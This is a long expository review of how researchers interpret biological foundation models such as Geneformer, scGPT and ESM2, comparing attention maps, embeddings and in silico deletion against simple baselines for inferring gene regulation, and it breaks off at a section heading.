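# Mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models beyond attention patterns and embeddings

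## The models, the biology they are trained on, and two meanings of "mechanism"

Biological foundation models are large neural networks that learn from broad, unlabelled biological data, such as the gene activity of millions of cells, the sequences of proteins, or the DNA of whole genomes. Researchers then reuse them for many narrower tasks. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained network's internal parts compute its outputs. If a network trained on cell data predicts gene activity well because its weights encode how genes control one another, then interpreting it might reveal biology that nobody has measured, as well as explain the network itself. Whether this works depends a good deal on the model's inputs and training objective.

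### How a cell becomes an input

A cell uses a gene by copying it into RNA, which usually serves as the template for a protein. Nearly all cells in a body carry the same genes, but a neuron and a liver cell differ in which genes they copy and how much. Single-cell RNA sequencing measures these differences. Researchers separate a tissue into single cells, attach a barcode to each cell's RNA to identify the cell, sequence the pooled RNA, and count the molecules from each gene in each cell. The result is a table of these counts, with a row for each cell and a column for each gene. The method catches only a fraction of the molecules, so a zero may mean that the cell had no RNA from that gene or that the method missed it. The total count also varies between cells for purely technical reasons.

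Most single-cell models are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer takes a sequence of tokens, the discrete units of its input. Genes in a cell have no inherent order, unlike words in a sentence, and the three models below handle this differently. The example used here is an invented T cell with five genes: ACTB, which makes a structural protein in practically every cell; B2M, also active almost everywhere; CD3E, which encodes part of the T-cell receptor; GATA3, which controls other genes; and HBB, a haemoglobin gene that is inactive in T cells. The "usual share" column is also invented.

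| Gene | Count | Share of the cell's RNA | Usual share | Ratio | Place in Geneformer | Value in scGPT (two bins) | Place in Cell2Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACTB | 40 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.0 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| B2M | 30 | 0.375 | 0.250 | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| CD3E | 6 | 0.075 | 0.030 | 2.5 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| GATA3 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.0125 | 4.0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| HBB | 0 | 0 | any | 0 | absent | 0 | absent |

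Geneformer orders genes by how active they are relative to their typical level. In *Transfer learning enables predictions in network biology*, Theodoris, Xiao and colleagues (2023) divided each gene's count by the cell's total, divided the result by that gene's nonzero median across a corpus of about 30 million cells, and ranked the genes from highest to lowest. GATA3 therefore comes first in the example, although it has the lowest nonzero count. The method is designed to rank housekeeping genes such as ACTB lower and genes that distinguish cell types higher. However, the model receives only the order, so the tenfold difference between ACTB and GATA3 is lost.

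Cui, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *scGPT*, kept the amount as a separate input. They sorted each cell's nonzero counts into bins with equal numbers of genes, setting the bin edges separately for each cell so that the top bin always holds that cell's most active genes, however deeply it was sequenced. Each gene then enters as the sum of three vectors: one for its identity, one for its bin and one for any special condition, such as an experimenter having switched the gene off. Interpretability studies do not always use this format. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Causal circuit tracing reveals distinct computational architectures in single-cell foundation models*, fed scGPT continuous values instead of bins.

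*Cell2Sentence* (Levine, Rizvi and colleagues, 2024) uses no special architecture. It writes each cell as text, such as "ACTB B2M CD3E GATA3", with genes in descending order of expression, and fine-tunes the language model GPT-2 on these sentences, mostly cut to the first hundred genes. The ranking does not correct for a gene's usual level, so housekeeping genes come first. Converting expression to ranks discards some information, but on immune cells a straight line fitted to the logarithm of the rank recovered about 81 per cent of the variation in expression. Interpretability is harder because the language model's tokeniser may split a gene name into several pieces, so a gene need not correspond to one position. *Teaching machines the language of biology* (van Dijk and Perozzi, 2025) describes a later family, C2S-Scale, which applies the method to Google's Gemma models at sizes from 410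 million to 27 billion parameters.

### What each model learns to predict

Theodoris and colleagues hid 15 per cent of the genes in each cell and trained Geneformer to name the missing ones. In the example, the model might receive GATA3, a blank, B2M, ACTB, and the right answer would be CD3E. This is masked prediction, the method used to train the language model BERT, and the model can use genes on both sides of the blank. At least one later interpretability paper wrongly lists Geneformer as a next-token predictor. The original paper describes masking, as does *Scaling and quantization of large-scale foundation model enables resource-efficient predictions* (Chen, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the larger second version. That version has 316 million parameters, was trained on about 104 million cells and takes up to 4,096 genes per cell.

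scGPT's task hides amounts and leaves identities visible. The model receives the information that CD3E is present and has to output its bin, and the training loss is the squared difference between the guess and the true value. A hidden gene can draw on the known genes and on itself, never on other hidden genes. A second pass repeats the task with a single summary vector for the whole cell added to the input.

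Only Cell2Sentence predicts the next token. After "ACTB B2M", it should predict CD3E, and it cannot use GATA3 to do so because GATA3 comes later in the sentence. The same pair of genes can therefore interact in both directions inside Geneformer but in only one inside Cell2Sentence, for reasons unrelated to the cell. Anyone inferring the direction of a biological effect from a model's internals has to account for this difference first.

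None of these tasks is defined in terms of gene control. A network can fill the blank with CD3E simply because CD3E and GATA3 occur together in T cells. Cui and colleagues recommend a nearly identical fine-tuning task as useful for "effectively encoding co-expression among the genes in the dataset". Theodoris and colleagues make a stronger claim, crediting pretraining with "a fundamental understanding of network dynamics", which the training task alone does not establish. There is good evidence that Geneformer uses the other genes in the cell. Chen and colleagues compared it with always guessing the gene that most often occupies a given rank. A model trained on a tenth of the data clearly beat that strategy, and its accuracy rose in cells with more detected genes. These results do not show what kind of relation between genes the model uses.

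### Protein and DNA models

The amino acids in a protein form a chain, so the modeller does not have to choose an order for them. There are twenty standard kinds, and ESM2, a family of transformers from Meta with between 8 million and 15 billion parameters, treats each amino acid as one token. It is also trained by masked prediction. The useful signal comes from evolution. When two positions touch in the folded protein, a mutation at one often survives only alongside a compensating change at the other, so the two positions vary together across related proteins. A network that uses these dependencies predicts masked amino acids more accurately. The model is again learning from correlations, but these have a fairly direct physical cause, and researchers can check them against thousands of experimentally solved structures.

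Evo 2 is a DNA model, and *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026) reports that it was trained on 9 trillion base pairs, the letters of the genetic code. Each letter is a token, and the model is trained like a chatbot to predict the next token from those before it, as *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* explains. The computation needed for attention grows with the square of the input's length, which makes it impractical for genomes. *Transformer models in genomics* describes a line of DNA models that replace or supplement attention with operations that need less computation. Evo 2's architecture, StripedHyena, relies mostly on convolutions, which combine each position with others at fixed distances, and keeps a few attention layers. Attention maps therefore cover only part of what such a model does.

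### The parts of a transformer

The first step turns every token into a vector, a list of numbers: 1,152 of them in the largest Geneformer, 512 in scGPT. This vector then passes through a stack of layers (18 in the one, 12 in the other), and each layer adds something to it. Leaving out some rescaling, one layer does this to the vector $x$ at a position:

$$x \leftarrow x + \text{Attention}(x), \qquad x \leftarrow x + \text{MLP}(x)$$

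The running sum is called the residual stream. Every part of the network takes its input from this sum and adds its output back, so a researcher can intervene at any depth by changing the vector there and letting the rest of the computation run.

Attention moves information between positions. Each layer contains several attention heads that work side by side, 18 per layer in the largest Geneformer and 8 in scGPT. Lan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Transformer-based Single-Cell Language Model*, give the standard formula for one head:

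$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The head computes three shorter vectors from the vector at each position: a query, a key and a value, which form the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$. It scores each pair of positions by taking the dot product of one's query and the other's key and dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the length of the key. The softmax turns these scores into positive weights that sum to one. At the blank in the T cell, a head might put weight 0.6 on GATA3, 0.3 on B2M and 0.1 on ACTB. It then multiplies each gene's value vector by its weight and outputs the sum. An attention map is a plot of these weights, and much work on single-cell models treats it as a map of which gene regulates which. But a weight of 0.6 on a value vector close to zero adds almost nothing to the output, and whatever the head does output may have no effect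 on the prediction.

The MLP (multilayer perceptron) processes each position's vector separately. It expands the vector (from 1,152 numbers to 4,608 in the largest Geneformer), sets negative values to zero, and compresses the result back to the original length. Attention maps do not show this step.

At the end, the model turns the final vector into logits, one raw score for every possible answer. For Geneformer, the possible answers are 20,271 genes. If CD3E gets a logit of 3 and HBB a logit of 1, the model rates CD3E about 7.4 times as probable, since the softmax converts a difference of 2 into a factor of $e^2$. Logits are convenient for measuring how far an intervention inside the model moves the score of the right gene. scGPT is the exception, since it outputs an expression value directly.

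### Gene regulation and how biologists measure it

A transcription factor, such as GATA3, is a protein that binds DNA and raises or lowers the activity of particular genes, called its targets. A gene regulatory network has an arrow from each transcription factor's gene to each of that factor's targets. *CellVerse* (2025), a benchmark for language models in cell biology, defines an arrow from gene *a* to gene *b* to mean that perturbing *a* changes the expression of *b*. This definition includes indirect effects, where *a* acts on a third gene that acts on *b*. Other definitions require the transcription factor to bind near its target.

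Co-expression is a much weaker relation. Two genes are co-expressed if they tend to be active in the same cells, which can happen because they share a regulator or because the sample mixes cell types. CD3D and CD3E, for example, encode neighbouring parts of the T-cell receptor and rise and fall together across almost any blood sample, yet neither is a transcription factor. Regulation can also occur without clear co-expression. Cells switch on many transcription factors by modifying or relocating existing protein, so a factor can strongly control a target while the factor's own RNA level barely changes, and Geneformer and scGPT receive only RNA counts in pretraining.

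To establish a causal arrow between genes, biologists intervene. In CRISPRi, a short guide RNA steers a disabled version of the gene-cutting protein Cas9 to the start of a chosen gene, where it blocks the gene from being copied into RNA. In Perturb-seq, researchers apply thousands of different guides to one pool of cells, then sequence each cell individually to identify its guide and measure its full expression profile. Comparing cells that share a guide with control cells, whose guides match no gene, shows which other genes changed expression. The knockdown is partial, and in the data that Kendiukhov used, from a screen by Joseph Replogle and colleagues, the targeted gene typically kept about 35 per cent of its normal RNA. The comparison also cannot by itself separate direct targets from indirect ones.

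The Replogle data are also an awkward test of Geneformer because they come from K562, a leukaemia line, and RPE1, a retinal line immortalised so that it keeps dividing. Theodoris, Chen and their colleagues deliberately excluded cancer cells and immortalised lines from the training data for both versions of Geneformer, because they worried that heavy mutation rewires the gene network. scGPT was also trained on normal human tissue. A mismatch between either model and a knockdown screen may therefore arise partly because the model wasn't trained on such cells.

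ChIP-seq measures where a transcription factor binds to DNA. An antibody pulls the factor out of the cell together with the DNA attached to it, and sequencing shows where that DNA belongs in the genome. This gives direct evidence of physical contact, which Perturb-seq lacks, but a factor can bind near a gene without affecting it. Binding is also very common. The ChIP-seq collection that Kendiukhov used, from the public ENCODE project, contains about 1.5 million links between 184 transcription factors and 22,076 genes, or 37.5 per cent of all possible pairs. With so many pairs linked, even a flawless list of predictions would be enriched only about 2.7-fold over chance.

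### Reference databases and a score for rankings

Most evaluations do not go back to raw experiments. They use databases, of which three turn up constantly:

- TRRUST lists transcription factors and their targets as reported in published papers, roughly 8,400 links for 800 human factors.
- STRING scores pairs of proteins for physical or functional association. Co-expression is one of the kinds of evidence behind its scores, so a co-expression method that agrees with STRING is partly agreeing with itself.
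- Gene Ontology is a controlled vocabulary of biological processes, molecular functions and cell locations, with lists of the genes that belong to each term. Two genes can share a term without either affecting the other.

All three are incomplete, and they have more entries for some genes because those genes have been studied more. A pair missing from TRRUST may never have been tested, but an evaluation will normally count it as false.

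These evaluations usually report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a method scores a random true link above a random false one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Suppose a method gives two true links scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three false links scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. The true link at 0.9 scores higher than all three false links, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than two of them. The true link therefore ranks higher in five of the six comparisons, and the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. If the "false" link at 0.7 is real but missing from the database, correcting its label raises the AUROC to 1, because every true link then scores higher than every false one.

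A method with a decent AUROC can also produce a useless list of predicted links. If there are 10 true links and 10,000 false ones, a cut-off that keeps 8 of the true links and a tenth of the false ones returns 1,000 wrong answers along with the 8 right ones.

### Causes in the model and causes in the cell

Interpretability researchers use "mechanism" to mean the chain of internal steps by which a network turns input into output. Biologists use it to mean the chain of molecular events by which one gene's product changes the activity of another. Kendiukhov uses "model-internal causality" for links established by intervening on the model and "biological causality" for real regulatory links in cells.

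Suppose that, in the T cell with the blank, one head in Geneformer copies information from GATA3 to the blank and a later MLP uses it to raise the logit for CD3E. A researcher sets the head's output to zero, and the logit drops in every T cell tested. This is solid causal evidence about Geneformer, but it leaves open whether GATA3 protein switches CD3E on. Both genes may simply be active in T cells, in which case lowering GATA3 in a living cell would not change CD3E. The head would still be useful to the model because it improves predictions on the kind of data the model trained on. Those data overwhelmingly describe unperturbed cells and very seldom show how a cell changes when one gene is turned down.

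The field's vocabulary can blur the distinction between a mechanism in the model and a mechanism in the cell. Theodoris and colleagues devised "in silico deletion", in which they remove a gene from the ranked list that represents a cell in Geneformer and measure how far the model's vectors for the remaining genes shift. This is an intervention on the model's input, though the name suggests a knockout experiment. When they applied it to fetal heart muscle cells, one of the genes with the largest effect was TEAD4, a transcription factor they had not expected. They then knocked out TEAD4 in heart tissue grown from stem cells, and the tissue contracted with less force. This second experiment shows that TEAD4 matters to heart tissue, but it does not show which genes TEAD4 controls there or how Geneformer computed such a large effect for its deletion.

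## How attention maps and embeddings became the standard evidence

Most attempts to interpret single-cell models have relied on attention weights or on embeddings, the vectors that a model computes for each gene or for a whole cell. In silico deletion is an embedding method because its result is a shift in embeddings. Attention and embedding analysis both came from research on language models, and researchers applied them to proteins before cells.

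### From attention weights to a gene network

*scPRINT*, which introduces a rival single-cell model, contains a typical recipe for Geneformer. Run a cell through the model and average the attention matrices of all heads. Geneformer receives only the genes detected in that cell, so copy the result into a larger matrix with a row and a column for every gene, leaving the other entries blank. Then average over cells, allowing for the blanks. If $\alpha_{ij}^{(c,h)}$ is the weight that gene $i$ puts on gene $j$ in cell $c$ and head $h$, the score for the pair is

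$$S_{ij} = \frac{1}{|C_{ij}|}\sum_{c \in C_{ij}} \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \alpha_{ij}^{(c,h)}$$

where $H$ is the number of heads and $C_{ij}$ is the set of cells in which both genes appear.

Suppose an invented model has two heads and is run on three T cells. The attention weights from CD3E to GATA3 are 0.6 and 0.2 in the first cell and 0.3 and 0.1 in the second, and GATA3 is not detected in the third. Averaging over heads gives 0.4 and 0.2 for the first two cells, and averaging those gives a score of 0.3. Counting the third cell as zero would reduce the score to 0.2, and would lower the scores of any gene that sequencing often misses.

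The researcher then either keeps the highest-scoring pairs as attention edges and counts how many appear in a database such as TRRUST, or computes an AUROC over the whole ranking.

Averaging attention across heads can hide a specialised head. The largest Geneformer has 324 heads, and if one gives a gene a weight of 0.6 while the rest give it 0.001, the mean is below 0.003. The direction of an edge is also hard to interpret. The documentation for stFormer's *Construct Gene Regulatory Network* describes turning averaged attention into a directed graph, but a large $\alpha_{ij}$ only means that the vector at gene $i$ draws on the vector at gene $j$. A regulator and its target each help to predict the other, so training by masking encourages a model to learn both relationships.

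The protein version of this analysis was more careful. Vig, Madani and colleagues (2020), in *BERTology Meets Biology*, ran 5,000 protein sequences through transformers and examined each head separately. They kept only attention weights above a threshold $\theta$ of 0.3 and computed the share of the surviving pairs that had some property $f$:

$$p_\alpha(f) = \frac{\sum f(i,j)\,\mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij} > \theta]}{\sum \mathbb{1}[\alpha_{ij} > \theta]}$$

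Here $f(i,j)$ is 1 if the pair has the property and 0 otherwise, and the sums run over all pairs in all sequences. Two amino acids counted as a contact if they were within 8 ångströms of each other in the folded protein but at least six positions apart in the chain. Contacts make up 1.3 per cent of all pairs, but they made up between 44.5 and 63.2 per cent of the high-attention pairs in the best head of each of five models. None of the models had been trained on structures. Vig and colleagues compared their results with those from shuffled attention weights and corrected for the number of heads they had searched. They also warned that their analyses were "purely associative" and that they had not tried to establish that attention causes anything in the model's behaviour.

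Single-cell researchers took up attention soon afterwards. According to the survey by Lan and colleagues, the team behind scBERT, an early single-cell model built on BERT, used attention weights and the gene-set tool Enrichr to show which genes contributed to the model's output. Theodoris and colleagues examined the 24 heads of the original Geneformer in cells from the lining of the aorta. A fifth of the heads put significantly more weight on transcription factors than on other genes, and some favoured the central genes of a network involved in heart-valve disease. They concluded that pretraining had encoded "network hierarchy" in the attention weights. But the heads that favoured central genes also favoured the top-ranked genes in each cell, across several cell types with different genes at the top. Geneformer's ranking moves transcription factors towards the top by design, so a head that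 put more weight on top-ranked genes, whatever they were, might produce much the same result.

By 2026 the practice was common enough to draw criticism. In *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov (2026) objects that later studies adopted attention edges as proxies for regulation "without rigorous validation". The review *Advancing bioinformatics with language models* presents attention matrices as the way Geneformer and scGPT infer regulatory relationships.

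### Clustering, probing and deleting

The simplest way to analyze embeddings is to plot them. Theodoris and colleagues combined each cell's gene vectors into one cell vector and looked at which cells clustered together. In data from aortic aneurysms, the cells grouped mainly by type and condition, whereas in the raw data differences between patients also affected the grouping.

Researchers can also build gene networks from gene embeddings. scGPT's tutorial *GRN Inference on Pre-trained Model* retrieves the model's gene embeddings, builds a network from them, extracts groups of related genes as "gene programs" and plots how active each program is in different cell types. BioLLM is a toolkit that runs several models through one interface. Its *Gene Regulatory Network (GRN) Task* computes the Euclidean distance between every pair of gene embeddings and infers potential regulatory links from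 those distances. The distance from GATA3 to CD3E is the same as the distance from CD3E to GATA3, so distances alone cannot show which gene regulates the other.

A probe is a small classifier or regression, often linear, that a researcher trains on the model's frozen vectors to predict a known property. If it succeeds on new examples, the vectors contain information about that property. Vig and colleagues used probes alongside attention analysis and found that information about contacts built up gradually in the embeddings over many layers, but appeared in the attention weights only in the last one or two.

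In silico deletion goes a step further, because it changes the input. Researchers commonly measure the shift of each remaining gene $j$ by cosine similarity, which is 1 when its vectors before and after the deletion of gene $g$ point the same way:

$$\text{shift}_j = 1 - \cos\big(h_j,\; h_j^{(-g)}\big)$$

If the similarity between a gene's embeddings before and after removing GATA3 is 0.99 for ACTB and 0.90 for CD3E, the shifts are 0.01 and 0.10, and CD3E looks like the gene that depends on GATA3. Theodoris and colleagues tested this method on GATA4, a transcription factor whose mutations cause heart defects. Deleting GATA4 from fetal heart muscle cells shifted the embeddings of its direct targets, the genes it binds near according to ChIP-seq, more than those of its indirect targets. For genes that both GATA4 and its partner TBX5 bind, deleting the two together caused a larger shift than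 the sum of the shifts from deleting each alone.

Those are good results, and the method has spread to applied work. *Identification and experimental validation of CCL26 as a core comorbid gene*, a study of eczema and allergic asthma, overexpressed genes in Geneformer and measured whether the cells moved towards the disease state. But simpler factors also affect the size of a shift. In *Do single-cell foundation models need 512 dimensions for one number?*, Zhang, Yang and Li (2026) ran thousands of gene deletions in scGPT and in similar transformers that they had trained themselves. How common the gene is, its expression bin and how many genes the cell has together explained a quarter to a half of the variation in the shifts, and nearly all of it in untrained networks. On synthetic data with planted regulators, deletion identified the regulators better than gene frequency alone, but only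 when the expression values carried information.

### Why work rarely went further

In *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) reviewed the literature and found that studies of single-cell models have largely examined intermediate representations. Nobody seems to have surveyed researchers about why, so any explanation is partly inference.

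Attention maps and embeddings are easy to get. One setting makes stFormer return its attention scores, and the models are built to produce embeddings. Removing an attention head takes more work, because a researcher has to alter the computation while it runs and needs some behaviour to measure afterwards. Some models also make intervention awkward. Kendiukhov removed heads only from Geneformer, because scGPT lacks the built-in switch for turning heads off that BERT-type models have. Lan and colleagues note that scGPT also uses Flash-Attention, which saves memory by never storing the full matrix of attention weights. A researcher who wants the matrix has to substitute a slower implementation. How this affects researchers' choices is a guess. It would discourage attention maps as much as interventions, and it might be one reason why scGPT's own tutorial uses embeddings.

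TRRUST and STRING made scoring easy because they are free to download and comparing a matrix with them takes minutes, whereas a new knockdown screen requires a laboratory. This use of the databases is documented. It plausibly also lowered the demand for better evidence, since the comparison yields a number that looks like validation, but that is an inference.

Researchers' expectations probably mattered too. A LessWrong post summarising Kendiukhov's evaluation, *mechanistic interpretability of biological foundation models*, describes an "implicit narrative" in the field that attention encodes regulatory networks and that extracting them only requires finding the right layer, average and threshold. Someone who believes this has little reason to test whether the attention heads have any effect. However, this description comes from a critic of the approach.

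The most fundamental obstacle may be that a cell profile offers no well-defined behaviour to explain. Kendiukhov points out that circuit discovery in language models succeeded on "well-defined behaviours", while gene regulation depends on context, involves many factors at once and is only partly recorded. The rest of this argument is inference. The prompt "The capital of France is" has one right next word, and replacing "France" with "Italy" changes it, so a researcher can trace which parts of the model carry the difference. When a gene is masked in a T cell's profile, CD3E may be the recorded answer, but CD3D would have been nearly as good a guess, and which gene fills that rank depends partly on which molecules the sequencing happened to catch. There is also no obvious small edit to the profile that would change one right answer into another.

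A last plausible reason is that few people know both activation patching and Perturb-seq, though the only evidence for this is the general makeup of the two fields.

### Information that a model holds and information that it uses

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues call attention "output-agnostic". In the T cell with a blank, the attention map is the same whether we want to explain CD3E's high logit or HBB's low one. The map also covers only one step of the computation, leaving out the value vectors and the MLPs, and it becomes harder to interpret in deeper layers. By the tenth layer, the vector at GATA3's position contains information from many other genes, so weight on that position is no longer simply weight on GATA3. The LessWrong post reports that including the value vectors in the edge scores, a natural fix for their omission, did worse than using the raw attention weights.

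Natural language processing researchers had debated the same problem in 2019. Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace trained text classifiers and question-answering models and found that attention weights often agreed poorly with other measures of a word's importance, such as the effect of removing the word. For many inputs, they could also construct very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They argued that when two incompatible attention maps fit the same prediction, neither explains it.

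Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied that this test was too easy to pass. Jain and Wallace had searched for alternative weights one input at a time, keeping the rest of the network fixed, so no trained model would have produced those alternatives. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention weights. They then used each set of weights to guide a simpler network, which performed better with the original weights than with the alternatives. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation.

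The reply shows that attention can carry meaningful information about a model, but it does not justify treating an attention map as an explanation without a test. Both sides also worked mainly with recurrent networks that had a single attention layer, where the map is much easier to relate to the output than in a model as deep as Geneformer.

Embeddings raise a similar problem, because a probe can decode information that the model does not use. Zhang and colleagues tested this in transformers where three numbers per cell accounted for much of what the model predicted. The most important of these tracked how many genes the sequencing had detected. A linear probe recovered the three numbers with an $R^2$ of 0.87 at layer 5. Zhang and colleagues then took pairs of cells and swapped the part of the vector that lay along the probe's directions. If the model used those directions, each cell's predictions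 should have moved towards the other's. The swap transferred only 0.23 per cent of the difference, less than swapping three random directions did. The probe had found directions that correlate with the cell's state, but the model computed its predictions from something else in the vector. The probe's accuracy alone would not have revealed this, though it is a single result in a controlled model.

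### Protein contacts, where attention works

The best case for reading attention comes from the protein models where the practice began. Thorstenson (2026), in *Protein contacts are already in the attention*, compared an attention readout with a more computationally demanding method, the Categorical Jacobian, across nine model variants. The Jacobian replaces each amino acid with each of the 19 alternatives in turn and records how the model's predictions change at every other position. For a protein of length $L$, this takes $19L + 1$ runs of the model, or 5,701 for a protein of 300 amino acids, while the attention readout takes one. Thorstenson ranked the attention heads by how well they identified contacts in ten proteins of known structure, then took the unweighted average of the best few.

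In the seven bidirectional models with at least 35 million parameters, the attention readout beat the best available version of the Jacobian. The fairest test used 29 proteins that had no close match in a large sequence database and whose structures were published after ESM-2's training data was collected. On these proteins, the attention readout from the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 was nine percentage points more precise than the Jacobian. Both methods scored 30 to 36 points lower than on the older benchmark, so some of their earlier success may have come from proteins that the models had practically memorised, although the newer proteins may also be harder. Both methods lost the signal in two models that predict each amino acid from the preceding ones. Thorstenson treats this only as an association because those models differ from the others in several ways.

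The attention readout is still a correlation, but the Jacobian gives it unusually strong support. The Jacobian measures how changing the input changes the output, and its success shows that the model's predictions depend on pairs of amino acids in contact.

Nobody appears to have tested directly why attention maps work for protein contacts and not for gene regulation, but two differences probably matter. Contact is symmetric, so the direction of attention can be ignored, whereas regulation has a direction that attention weights don't reliably reveal. The evidence for checking predictions also differs. A solved structure shows whether nearly any two positions are in contact, and the answer is roughly fixed for a given protein. Regulatory links may vary by cell type, and databases list only some of them.

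The training task probably matters most. Attending to the amino acids in contact with a hidden one helps a protein model predict it, whereas a single-cell model's best clue to a hidden CD3E gene is likely to be CD3D, which does not regulate it. *Towards Universal Gene Regulatory Network Inference*, a 2026 conference paper, attributes single-cell models' poor network inference to pretraining by reconstruction, which often fails to capture regulatory signals. Thorstenson's gain came from using labelled examples to select the right attention heads, but the usual Geneformer method averages all heads.

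### Testing 141 ideas about embedding geometry

Even if attention weights do not contain the regulatory network, the arrangement of genes in embedding space might, much as Evo 2's internal vectors appear to reflect the tree of life. *What topological and geometric structure do biological foundation models learn?* (Kendiukhov, 2026) reports the broadest search for such structure. A language model ran the search in a loop in which one part proposed hypotheses, another wrote and ran the code, and the results shaped the next proposals. It tested 141 hypotheses in 52 rounds over about 16 hours, and Kendiukhov published both the failures and the successes.

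The tests used scGPT's gene vectors at each of its 12 layers, averaged over cells from immune tissue and two lung datasets. Most checked whether some geometric property helps distinguish known regulatory pairs from other pairs, using held-out transcription factors or targets. Each result had to beat a null model, a version of the data with the structure of interest scrambled. The weakest null shuffled the numbers in the vectors across genes. A stricter one shuffled the regulatory labels only among gene pairs with similar co-expression. The strictest audit required a result to beat every type of null at once.

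| Outcome | Hypotheses |
|---|---|
| Clearly negative | about 70 |
| Inconclusive | about 30 |
| Positive in direction | about 40 |
| Of those, passed their main null | about 27 |
| Of those, passed the strictest audit | fewer than 15 |

Of the 141 hypotheses, 84 survived correction for multiple testing, but the choice of null mattered more than this correction. For instance, gene vectors formed more loops than shuffled vectors in at least 11 of the 12 layers in every tissue. The effect disappeared in all 24 tests when the null instead rewired the nearest-neighbour graph while preserving each gene's number of neighbours. A measure based on random walks between neighbouring genes improved the AUROC for regulatory pairs by 0.017. Matching for co-expression cut the gain to 0.008, and it was no longer significant in two of the three datasets.

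scGPT and Geneformer did arrange genes in similar ways. After a transformation that aligned the two spaces as closely as possible, the correlation between them was 0.80, and a gene's nearest neighbour in the other model was the same gene 72 per cent of the time. Yet 19 other methods for matching individual genes between the models got fewer than 1 per cent right, perhaps because the successful alignment started from genes already paired by name. Kendiukhov takes the agreement as strong evidence that the geometry reflects real biology. That seems too quick. Both models learned from public human single-cell data, so they would also share its co-expression patterns and its technical quirks.

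The finding Kendiukhov ranks as strongest came from combining geometry with information on whether transcription factors activate or repress their targets, and it beat its nulls in all 22 tests. In a later breakdown on immune tissue, local curvature in the embedding space gave an AUROC of 0.591, and adding distances and clusters raised it to 0.597. Adding an indicator from DoRothEA, a database of transcription factors and their targets, raised it to 0.946, and the activation and repression labels from TRRUST, a similar database, raised it to 0.975. Most of the apparent success at recognising regulation therefore came from these databases, so Kendiukhov softened the claim.

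What remained was weak and mostly confined to immune tissue, the only one of the three datasets with a positive average margin in the strictest audit. Immune cells may have more sharply separated regulatory programmes, or the databases may cover them better. Because earlier tests had repeatedly used the same three datasets, Kendiukhov also checked the main results on kidney tissue with all settings frozen. The curvature measure held up, improving the AUROC by 0.077 over plain distance, compared with 0.026 originally. But the loops beat even the weakest null in only six of the 12 layers.

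## Do attention-derived gene networks add anything? Statistical tests against simple baselines

Databases such as TRRUST can show whether attention edges resemble known regulation, but not whether the edges help predict how a cell responds when an experimenter turns down one of its genes. Kendiukhov examined both questions for scGPT and Geneformer in a preprint first posted in February 2026. The journal version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability* (Kendiukhov, 2026), came out in July. It separates the two questions explicitly and adds control experiments.

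The answers can differ. A transcription factor may control a gene whose level other regulators hold steady, so knocking down the factor causes no measurable change. Conversely, some genes that respond to a knockdown are only indirect targets.

### Attention, correlation and single-gene scores

The main test used the Replogle screen of K562 cells. For each knocked-down gene, Kendiukhov ranked about 2,000 highly variable genes by the strength of their attention edges to it. The attention weights came from layer 13 of the largest Geneformer model, run on 2,000 control cells. A gene counted as a responder if its expression changed significantly after the knockdown, with a log fold change above 0.5. Ranking by attention had an average AUROC of 0.704 over 280 knockdowns, compared with 0.703 for ranking by Spearman correlation, which measures how consistently the expression of two genes rises and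 falls together.

Layer 13 was a fair choice because it had done best at recovering TRRUST links in brain cells before Kendiukhov looked at any K562 knockdowns. Cross-validation instead selected layer 15, with an AUROC of 0.743, but attention still beat correlation in only 161 of the 280 knockdowns. Attention from a model pretrained on about 104 million cells therefore did little or no better than correlation, which can be computed from a few thousand.

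Scores that ignore gene pairs did much better. On a smaller set of 151 knockdowns, ranking genes by their variance across control cells gave an AUROC of 0.88. Mean expression gave 0.84, and the dropout rate (the share of cells in which sequencing detected no RNA from the gene) gave 0.81.

These scores rank the genes in the same order for every knockdown, which can still give a high AUROC. In a screen of five genes, for example, genes 1 and 2 might respond when gene A is turned down, and genes 1 and 3 when gene B is turned down. Ranking the genes 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 both times gives an AUROC of 1 for A and 0.83 for B, without using any information about which gene was targeted. A decent AUROC on a knockdown screen is therefore no evidence that a method has found which genes regulate which.

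### Why variable genes respond to so many knockdowns

Part of the explanation is that statistical tests detect changes more easily in abundant genes. If a gene averages 0.02 counted molecules per cell, a hundred cells contain about two of its molecules, too few to distinguish a halving from chance, whereas at an average of 10 they contain about a thousand, and a halving is obvious. Abundant genes tend to have a larger variance, so variance partly measures how easily a test can detect a change.

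Biology probably contributes too. Untreated K562 cells differ in cell-cycle stage, growth rate and stress level, and many of the genes whose expression varies between cells vary with these conditions. Knocking down an essential gene often slows growth or causes stress, which changes the expression of many of the same genes regardless of the target. A gene whose expression hardly varies among control cells is more likely to be tightly regulated, and most knockdowns will have little effect on it.

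The pattern also appears outside this screen. *Differential Expression Enrichment Tool (DEET)* describes earlier work in which Crow and colleagues analysed 635 comparisons between human samples. Genes involved in inflammation, cellular responses and the material around cells often changed regardless of the comparison, while housekeeping genes seldom did. Housekeeping genes are highly expressed but stable, which may be why variance outperforms mean expression. *GEOlimma* criticises a standard statistical method for assuming that every gene is equally likely to change, which it calls biologically unrealistic. *Predictive features of gene expression variation reveal mechanistic link with differential expression* trained a classifier to separate genes whose expression varies a lot between people from those whose expression varies little, then used it on other genes to predict which ones often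 change in experiments.

Kendiukhov calls this property of a gene "target susceptibility". Any score that favours susceptible genes will look good on a knockdown screen, and attention might favour them.

### Adding attention to the gene-level features

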